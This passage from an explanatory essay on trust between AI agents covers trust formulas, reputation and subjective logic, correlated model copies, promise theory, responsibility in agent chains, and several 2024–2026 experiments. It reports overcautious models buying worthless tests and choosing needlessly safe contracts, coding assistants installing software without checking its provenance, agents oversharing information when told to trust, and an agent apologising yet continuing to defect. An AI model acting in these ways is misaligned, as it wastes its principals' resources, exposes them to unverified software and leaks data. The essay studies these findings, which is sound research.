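A sceptic can accept all this and still object that a trustor must have something to lose. If the scan reader is wrong, a radiologist who trusted it may harm her patient, lose her job or feel ashamed. If the scheduling agent acts on a false flag, the patient loses his place in the queue and the hospital pays for the mistake, but nothing changes for the agent.

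Buechner makes a similar objection to experiments by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz. She gave programs a "social consciousness" factor, which measured how much an agent benefits from being a "good guy". She held that agents with a high factor deserve people's trust. Buechner thinks the factor is meaningless, because no program could know what it means to be a good guy.

One reply, from Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, is that an agent has something at stake if it has a goal that can fail. The scheduling agent aims to get urgent patients treated quickly, and a false flag works against that goal. The sceptic can answer that in this sense a thermostat has something at stake whenever someone opens a window. A designer could go further and make each mistake limit what the agent can do later, perhaps by reducing the number of beds it may assign, but it would still be unclear whether the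 agent minded.

A better reply is that people sometimes trust on behalf of others. When a nurse chooses a surgeon for an unconscious patient, the patient bears nearly all the risk, yet we would still say that the nurse trusts the surgeon. So a trustor doesn't have to be the one who would be harmed. The sceptic can say that the nurse cares about the patient and has to answer for her choice, while the scheduling agent does neither. This seems right, so the dispute is about whether trust requires caring or having to answer for one's choices. The scheduling agent doesn't trust if either is required, but it does if trust requires only taking a risk for the sake of a goal.

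Marsh (2021), in *Trust Systems*, takes the generous view that humans are "emphatically not the only beings" that think in terms of trust.

A machine that doesn't care about losses needs someone to tell it how large they are. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent does 100 units of harm if it ignores a genuine emergency, and 4 units if it acts on a false flag and delays another patient. It should then act on any flag with more than a 4/104, or 3.8%, chance of being genuine. If the hospital forgot to include the harm to the delayed patient, the agent would act on every flag with any chance of being genuine, whereas a human scheduler would probably notice the people waiting.

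### How machines compute trust

Stephen Marsh gave the first well-known formula for machine trust in his 1994 doctoral thesis at Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. He distinguishes an agent's general readiness to trust, its trust in a particular partner, and its trust in that partner in a particular situation. He calculates the last of these by multiplying three numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust in the partner

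Utility is what the agent expects to gain, and importance is how much the situation matters to it. The agent cooperates if the result is above a threshold:

threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust in the partner)

Suppose the scheduling agent rates the utility of accepting a flag at 0.8, its importance at 0.9 and its own general trust in the scan reader at 0.7, which gives a situational trust of about 0.50. If it rates the risk at 0.5 and the scan reader's competence at 0.8, the threshold is 0.30, so it accepts the flag. With the risk rated at 0.9 instead, the threshold rises to 0.54 and the agent rejects the flag.

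The formulas show how an agent could turn trust into a decision, but they have odd features. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it never affects the decision. An agent also trusts its partner more when the agent has more to gain, which seems closer to a willingness to take risks than to a good opinion of the partner.

An agent can also calculate its trust in a person. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as a belief about someone's trustworthiness, which an agent computes as a weighted sum of the person's ability, benevolence and integrity. The paper's example is a car that gives a human driver instructions and takes over when there is danger. To judge whether the driver will follow an instruction, the car also has to estimate how far the driver trusts it. If the car rates the driver's ability at 0.9,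 benevolence at 0.6 and integrity at 0.8, and gives ability half the weight and the others a quarter each, its trust in the driver is 0.8. A car that weighted benevolence most heavily would trust the driver less.

Reputation systems let agents use one another's experience. After r good results and s bad ones, a common method estimates the chance of success next time as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the same rule the radiologist used for her error rate. But this single score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang's subjective logic does, by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). After 9 good flags out of 10, the scheduling agent's belief is 0.75 and its uncertainty is 0.17. After 900 out of 1,000, its belief is 0.90 and its uncertainty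 is 0.002. The agent could ask for a recheck in the first case and accept flags in the second.

Any such score is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. A bad agent can return under a new name, or create a hundred accounts that praise it. Chandrasekharan objects to formal models of trust that rely on centrally stored representations of the world, and develops an alternative from the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle. The principle says that a signal is believable if faking it would hurt a cheat too much to be worthwhile. For instance, a new scan reader might offer to pay for every false flag in its first month, which would ruin a bad one.

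### Trust along a chain

Suppose the hospital is considering a second scan reader. The scheduling agent has no record of the new reader's work, but an agent at another hospital recommends it. The scheduling agent estimates a 0.9 chance that the recommender is reliable and, if it is, a 0.9 chance that the new reader will get a given scan right. The chance that the recommender is reliable and the new reader gets the scan right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

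This calculation, called discounting, assumes that the second figure applies only if the recommender is reliable and that an unreliable recommender's word provides no evidence. The scan reader could still be right when the recommender is unreliable, so 0.81 is a minimum. If it had an even chance of being right in that case, the total would be 0.86. Subjective logic keeps the two cases separate by assigning 0.81 to belief, 0.09 to disbelief and 0.10 to uncertainty.

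Long chains soon become useless. With five links of 0.9 the figure is 0.59, and with seven it is 0.48.

The arithmetic also shows why trust need not be transitive. Suppose every agent in a network trusts a partner only if its confidence in that partner is at least 0.85. If A's confidence in B is 0.9 and B's confidence in C is 0.9, A's confidence in C is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A therefore trusts B and B trusts C, but A doesn't trust C, even though all three use the same threshold and care about the same thing.

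Real agents often differ in both respects. The other hospital may have plenty of empty beds, so its agent can recommend a scan reader whose false alarms would overwhelm a hospital with few. Trusting B to read scans is also different from trusting B to judge other scan readers. An excellent scan reader may be unable to identify other good ones, and a program that can't read scans may keep accurate records of those that can. An agent should therefore store separate ratings for a partner's recommendations and its performance at the task.

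### Why copies make poor witnesses

An agent can also gain confidence by asking several other agents. Suppose three scan readers each get 90% of scans right and the scheduling agent follows the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, and the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 2.8%.

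If the three are copies of the same model, they make the same errors, so the majority is right only 90% of the time. The hospital has paid for two extra scan readers and learned nothing from them. Worse, the copies always agree, which looks reassuring. If genuine and false flags are equally likely beforehand and the scan readers are equally accurate on both, a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time when it comes from three independent readers, but only 90% of the time when it comes from three copies.

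Most groups fall in between. Suppose half of each scan reader's errors come from a shared cause, such as badly labelled training images, so that all three fail together on 5% of scans. If their other errors are independent, the majority is right about 94.2% of the time. Adding more scan readers with the same flaw could not raise this above 95%. The hospital would do better to replace one of them with a system trained on different images, even if that system were slightly less accurate.

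Copies also distort reputations. A partner with 20 good results and no bad ones has an estimated success rate of 21/22, or 95.5%. If ten agents pass on the same 20 results and the scheduling agent counts them as 200, the estimate rises to 99.5% without any new evidence. To prevent this, agents need to report which cases their scores come from. Two products with different names can also share an underlying model, so the hospital should compare their mistakes on scans where it knows the right answer. If they keep failing on the same patients, it should treat them as a single source.

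### Trust as a rate of checking

Promise theory can describe trust between machines without deciding whether they believe or care about anything. Mark Burgess proposed it in 2004 to describe autonomous software agents that maintained data centres. In this theory, an agent is anything whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine, and a promise is an intention that an agent shares with others. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to people and AI agents.

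Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. The scheduling agent can promise to find a bed within an hour if it receives an urgent flag, but it can't promise that the flag is correct. An offer also can't influence an agent until that agent accepts it. If the scan reader offers flags for adults and children but the scheduling agent accepts only those for adults, the flags for children have no effect.

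On the promise-theory account, trust is a matter of how often the receiver checks that the sender is keeping its promise, with less trust meaning more frequent checks. Suppose the scheduling agent receives ten flags a day and a fault makes every flag wrong. If it checks one flag in fifty at random, it will take five days on average to notice the fault, compared with half a day if it checks one in five.

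Taddeo also measures trust by the effort it saves, but a rate of checking has the advantage of including time. The right rate depends on how fast a partner can change as well as how reliable it has been. Daily checks may suit a scan reader that changes once a month, but they would be far too infrequent for an agent that rewrites its notes after every task. Software can change many times while a person is still reading its first reply.

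The account gives the hospital a rate of checking to set and record for each pair of agents, but it doesn't show that machines trust in the way people do. A factory samples its bolts more often after a bad batch, and few people would say that it trusts the bolts less in any sense that involves betrayal. The next task is to decide who is responsible when the rate of checking turns out to be too low.

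### Who answers for a failure

Burgess says that responsibility for outcomes lies downstream, with whoever receives a promise. An agent that depends on a single supplier could have found several and planned for failure. On this view, it doesn't help to blame a chatbot for a bad answer, because the user chose to rely on it. This is good advice for engineers, and it implies that the hospital should have a second scan reader ready. It fails as an account of blame, because it would hold the patient responsible for being furthest downstream. But Burgess ties this responsibility to the freedom to go elsewhere, which a sedated patient lacks, and he treats moral blame as a separate human judgement that the theory can't formalise.

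Other accounts focus on the people who build the machines. Wolf and colleagues hold that developers remain responsible for the effects of what they build, however sophisticated it is, and they count the people who clean and label the training data as developers. Their earlier example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after less than 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. They argued that developers take on an extra burden of care when their software learns from the public. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the systems that others rely on directly.

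Buechner treats machines as surrogates, so that people who entrust a task to a bank's program are really entrusting it to the bank's managers. This suggests that an organisation should answer for the programs it uses. But he adds that a machine is a surrogate only while it works properly, so a broken ticket machine no longer stands in for the airline. That may be a sensible limit on whom to trust, but it would be a bad rule for liability, because people most need the organisation to answer when its machine breaks. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

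Delegation between agents makes it harder to tell who is at fault. Suppose the scan reader sends a false flag, the scheduling agent gives the flagged patient a bed that another patient needed, and a transport agent takes the other patient to a hospital without the right surgeon. The scan reader's maker can say it promised 97% accuracy and delivered it. The scheduling agent's maker can say its product correctly followed an urgent flag, and the transport company can say it only carried out a booking. If the scheduling agent had hired the transport agent on its own, the hospital might not have known that the transport company was involved.

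It would help if each agent logged who gave it a task, which version of each program was running, what it checked and whose authority it acted on. The hospital could also forbid its agents to pass a task to anyone the hospital hasn't approved, as many building contracts forbid the use of unapproved subcontractors.

A chain of agents can harm patients even when perfect records show that no maker broke a promise. If five agents handle a case in turn, each fails 1% of the time independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, the chain fails in about 4.9% of cases. Every maker could still prove that its agent met a 99% standard, and none of them promised anything about the chain as a whole. The hospital put the chain together and offered it to patients, so it should be responsible for the overall failure rate, and it should measure that rate before it lets the agents work without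 a person watching.

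## How artificial agents trust one another in experiments

A hospital could test how much its scheduling agent trusts a new scan reader by running the two together before deployment and counting how often the agent checks the reader's results. Researchers have run comparable tests on language models since at least 2024, when *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* had them play trust games from economics. In these games, one player decides how much money to give another, who receives a multiple of it and chooses how much to return. GPT-4 agents behaved much as people do.

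These games may not measure trust. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of trust between two copies of the same model. The measures were one copy's answers to a psychological questionnaire about its partner, how much it said it would invest with the partner, and how often the partner's arguments changed its answer to a contentious question. The researchers first tried to build trust, for example through small talk or an instruction that described a long collaboration. Of the methods tested, combining small talk with such an instruction made the models easiest to persuade but least willing to invest. The questionnaire scores correlated only weakly, or even strongly negatively, with the other measures. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the results are a reason not to rely on asking a model whether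 it trusts its partner.

### A game in which checking costs money

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) measures trust by what agents pay to check on their teammates. Four agents have to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers make up a password. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the others score nothing.

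Agents A, B and C run on the model under test, while D is a script whose answers Chen controls. The agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not one another's answers. If an agent pays to solve D's puzzle and gets a different result, a competing answer appears on the public record. Nobody tells A, B and C when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from competing answers or from the death of a volunteer.

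Some models check more than others regardless of who their partners are, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones. On this measure, a model shows trust if it checks less than its memoryless version once it can remember that its partner has been reliable. Chen ran at least 50 memoryless games per model, five runs in which D was always right, and ten runs of 11 games for each of five failure schedules. The table leaves out games in which D was wrong.

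| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong in game 1 | Share of checks on D, no memory | Share of checks on D, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
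| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models in the table cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut it. GPT-5.4-mini cut it by about 40%, a drop that is statistically significant in Chen's main text but not in the appendix. The baseline is useful for interpreting GPT-5.4-mini's result because the model checked little to begin with. It checked a reliable team less often than either Claude model, so a raw count would make it look more trusting than they were.

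### Where suspicion falls, and how long it lasts

When teammate D failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. The Claude models kept spreading theirs across the team, including teammates who had made no mistake. In a hospital, an agent like GPT-5.1 would recheck the scan reader after it sent a false flag, whereas an agent like Opus might also recheck the laboratory and the transport service.

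Trust could also break down after it had formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game over the run, compared with 1.3 when D was always right. Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2.

The timing of the failures mattered too. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%, so even the Claude models singled out a partner that failed twice in a row. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the shares were only 37% and 24%. An agent that discounted old evidence would have been more suspicious in the second case, because D's last failure was more recent. Chen suggests that the agents remember a partner as a kind of story, and that two failures in a row make "D is unreliable" a better story than two scattered ones do.

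This finding rests mainly on the two Claude models, and even their results are not entirely consistent. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than after the scattered failures, though this average includes the three games before D failed. The effect of an early good record also varied. In the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5 than of one that had failed at the start, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the partner that had failed later.

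The total number of checks is an imperfect measure of trust in D because it includes checks on the other agents. Multiplying GPT-5.1's total by the share aimed at D gives about 0.20 checks on D per game without memory and 0.06 when D was reliable. The total fell by 2.4, so nearly all of the drop was in checks on A, B and C, which were copies of GPT-5.1.

Chen considers the objection that the models learned only that checks are expensive, and replies that D's record would then have made no difference. The results for GPT-5.1 support this reply, since it checked almost three times as much after one early failure as when D never failed. The results for Sonnet support it less well, because its total number of checks was 2.2 in both cases. Sonnet's redirection of its checks after two failures in a row is better evidence that it kept track of D.

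### Death by indecision

GPT-5.1 scored highest under every schedule, with 3.80 coins per agent per game when D was reliable and 2.60 when D failed in each of the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, never earning more than 1.17. In the games with an unreliable D, it volunteered a password about half as often as GPT-5.1, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody had volunteered. Chen concludes that making agents check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy.

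That claim holds when delay is dangerous. For example, a scheduling agent that rechecked every urgent flag would keep emergency patients waiting. But in Chen's game, someone dies in every round in which nobody acts, and indecision was the leading cause of death for all six models, accounting for 68% of deaths for GPT-5.1. A cautious model would do better in a game with a smaller penalty for waiting. The results also don't show that distrust made Gemini 2.5 Flash indecisive, since a model that has trouble committing to a decision might both check more and volunteer less.

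The best policy also depends on how often partners fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D was reliable, almost tying for first place, but only 1.92 when D failed twice at the start, the second-lowest result.

### Scenarios with a best answer

Chen's game shows how much each model checks, but not how much it should have checked. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which they could compute the best choice. Each scenario gives the model the relevant probabilities and prices, then asks it to make three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check it, help it or do without it. To find the best choice, they worked backwards from the last decision, using the rule

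cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best decisions afterwards.

In one scenario, an agent has to complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. It can give each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good (succeeding 90% of the time) and a 30% chance of being weak (succeeding 30% of the time). After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing the partner's skill at X, with good and weak equally likely. The change does not affect its skill at Y. A failure on the last job costs 12, and the backup for it costs 3.5.

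Suppose the agent gives the partner the first job and it succeeds.

1. The partner had a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 chance of succeeding, so the probability that it is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875.
2. The software change lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.
3. The chance that the partner succeeds at the last job is then 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735.
4. Relying on it has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. This is less than 3.5, so the agent should rely on it.

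If the first job fails, the same steps give an expected cost of 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference, because the partner's skill at Y is independent of its skill at X.

So the agent should give the old record less weight after the change, but not discard it. An agent that ignored the first success would estimate a 62% chance that the partner is good at X, expect relying on it to cost 3.94, and buy a backup it didn't need. But if the chance of a redraw were above about 52%, the backup would be the better choice even after a success. Similarly, if an update changes only how a scan reader handles children's scans, the reader's record on adults' scans still counts in full.

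Chu and Huang tested seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna in 74.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3%, and Qwen3.8 27B, which scored lowest, in 56.5%. Qwen's score was low partly because it formatted some answers poorly. An unreadable answer ended the scenario, and Qwen never reached 98 of its 972 decisions.

### Tests not worth buying

Many of the mistakes came from unnecessary tests. In 74 of the scenarios, an agent has two partners, one of which may later be replaced, and the agent can pay to test either one before starting work. In 32 of these, it should test neither. In those 32, the seven models bought 108 tests in total, 107 of them on the partner that was not due to be replaced.

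This is partly reasonable, because what an agent learns about a partner that is staying will remain useful. But the models did not weigh that benefit against the test's price. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. In 61 of the 108 cases, the test could not improve the agent's later decisions, so it would have been worthless even if it had been free. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of the 32 scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where it should have bought one.

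In 15 other scenarios, the best first move was to rely on a partner, in part because this would show how good the partner was. In one of these, an agent chooses between routes suggested by two advisers. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first, but shows only whether at least one of them worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sol made the best first move in all 15 scenarios and Sonnet in only one. Yet in seven matched scenarios that offered an audit for a fee, Sonnet bought the audit every time. It paid for information about a partner but usually missed the chance to get it by working with the partner.

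Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories to see whether they changed their decisions when the evidence called for it. Sonnet was right about whether to change its choice in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both histories in only 31. In one pair, the agent chooses a contract for a partner. It should keep the ordinary contract after good work and switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance after bad work. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after good work and an even safer, guaranteed contract after bad work. They responded to the partner's record but were one step too cautious both times. Chen's measure would not detect this, because it compares a model only with its own baseline.

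Knowing how reliable a partner is doesn't ensure a good decision either. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the models should have worked out. Among the decisions that could be compared, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones, while Haiku corrected six and made five new ones. These results fit poorly with Gambetta's definition, which equates trust with the estimate of a partner's reliability, because two agents can have the same estimate and face the same stakes but still rely on the partner to different degrees.

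### Learning which partner is reliable

Agents at work seldom receive a list of probabilities. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied whether models can judge partners from their past answers. They began with two partners, one always right and one always wrong, and trained small models to answer questions after seeing five earlier rounds. In some tests, they swapped the partners on the final question, so that the reliable one gave a wrong answer and the unreliable one a right answer. A model that relied on the partners' records should have done much worse on these tests. But when the partners also gave their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B mostly judged the latest answers and ignored the records. Its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming problems.

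To make models use the records, Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first sees only the earlier rounds and names the most reliable partner. It then sees the new question, the partners' answers and its own verdict on the partners, but not the earlier rounds. They also rewarded the small models during training for naming the right partner.

They then tested five models with four partners, one of which was always right while the other three gave wrong answers backed by plausible reasoning. A model that guessed would name the right partner 25% of the time. On 90 questions from a broad test of knowledge, the models named the right partner 82% to 100% of the time. On 40 difficult science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% to 92.5%, but the two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, scored only 40% to 52.5% despite their special training. A model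 that guessed would score 40% (16 of 40) or higher about 3% of the time, so the weakest result is only modest evidence of skill.

The earlier rounds showed each partner's answers but not which ones were correct, so a model needed some knowledge of the subject to tell which partners were reliable. This probably explains why the small models struggled with the science questions. A scheduling agent that can't read scans would have the same difficulty if it received only the scan reader's flags. To judge the scan reader's reliability, it would also need the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed.

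Once models had learned which partner to trust, they were more vulnerable if that partner became unreliable, as can happen after a bad update. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the partners' reliability on the science questions, and the partners gave no reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 35%. It scored 90% alone, so it must have given up many answers it would otherwise have got right. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85% to 75%, which suggests that it kept checking the trusted partner's answers against its own knowledge.

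Trust can be risky even when the partner's answers are good. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents disclose more information than they need to when they are told to trust one another more.

### Whether less checking is trust

Chen uses "trust" to mean holding back from checking a partner based on the partner's record, and makes no claim about what the models believe or whether they trust "in its fuller human sense". Chen argues that the word applies because an agent that skips a check is betting on its partner, and could die if the partner is wrong.

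Ryan and others who deny that anyone can trust a machine could accept every number in Chen's table and still call the result reliance, because the game doesn't test whether D has commitments or whether the other agents hold D responsible for anything. "Death" in the game also means only a score of zero, so the experiment leaves open whether anything is really at stake for the agents.

An experiment on apologies bears more closely on commitment. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, let them apologise, and then asked them to choose again. They collected 8,640 records from four models, each paired with itself. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but went on defecting even when the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, agents could pay compensation. After one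 agent had betrayed the other, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led both agents to cooperate, while those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral did not.

So an agent that apologises has not necessarily committed itself to doing better. But this doesn't show that agents can't make commitments, because people can make them and also apologise and then repeat the offence. The experiment also ended after the second choice, so an agent faced no later penalty for going back on its apology.

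Nguyen's account suggests a different test. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, an agent that trusts its partner should tend to ignore small doubts, even when it could resolve them for free. Chen's game charges for every check, so it can't separate an agent that has stopped questioning D from one that still has doubts but doesn't think a check is worth a coin. Making checks free after ten good games would help separate the two. Gemini 3 Flash's collapse when its trusted partner went wrong looks more like an unquestioning attitude, because the model could have checked the partner's answer against its own knowledge for free. But Zhou and colleagues designed the procedure to make models rely on the record, so the result may reflect the procedure more than the model.

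The experiments fit best with the view that trust is reliance with less checking, but they also show that a count of checks can easily mislead. Sonnet 5's many unnecessary tests may not reflect distrust, even though they look like it, because most of the models bought tests that couldn't affect their later decisions, and a distrustful agent would seem to gain little from those. Chen's comparison with a memoryless baseline partly solves this problem by removing habits unrelated to a partner's record. It doesn't show whether the remaining change in checking was sensible, so researchers need both kinds of experiment.

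### From games to working teams

In Chen's game and Chu and Huang's scenarios, the instructions list checking as one of the agent's options. An agent at work may have to think of checking on its own. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked coding assistants to install research software. Some copies came with evidence of where the software was from, such as a digital signature. The assistants opened this evidence before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials and never ran a command to verify it.

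One of the three models in those trials was Claude Sonnet 5, which had bought many unnecessary tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios. It accounted for 360 of the trials, so even if it was the model in all nine cases where the evidence was checked, it checked only 2.5% of the time. A model that checks too much in a game may therefore check far too little at work. The comparison is imperfect, because a source of software isn't a teammate. The neglect also doesn't count as trust by Chen's measure, because the assistants had no history with these sources that could have led them to check less.

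In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) found that agents in three-agent software teams usually rechecked one another's claims before acting on them.

Chen's game differs from a working team in other ways. D follows a script, so it can't take advantage of teammates who have stopped checking, as the exploiters in Perret and colleagues' model do. The puzzles use one- and two-digit arithmetic, so checks are easy and reliable. On harder problems, copies of a model could make the same mistake and endorse one another's wrong answers. D also fails often, with one failure in 11 games on even the mildest schedule. The hospital would need to know how its agent responds to a scan reader that fails once in fifty scans, and whether the agent notices when that rate doubles.

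Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so they can't say how much a model's choices would vary if it faced the same scenario again. Their scenarios also end after three decisions, whereas a scheduling agent might work with the same scan reader for years.

These results apply to particular versions of the models. Chen's paper appeared in June 2026, and none of its six models was among the seven that Chu and Huang tested by October. As of early December, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Chen found strong trust only in the four more capable models and suggested that cheaper models may make poor teammates. The sample included only two small models, both now superseded, so this is a hypothesis to test on current small models.

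This would not be hard to test. Chen's design needs 550 games with an unreliable partner and at least 50 memoryless ones for each model, plus the five runs with a reliable partner. A hospital could adapt the game to scans and run it each time the maker of its scheduling agent changed the underlying model. The hospital should also rerun the game after a change to the agent's memory. The agents in Chen's game carry what they know about D from one game to the next in a written summary, and summarising the same events differently could make the same model more or less suspicious.
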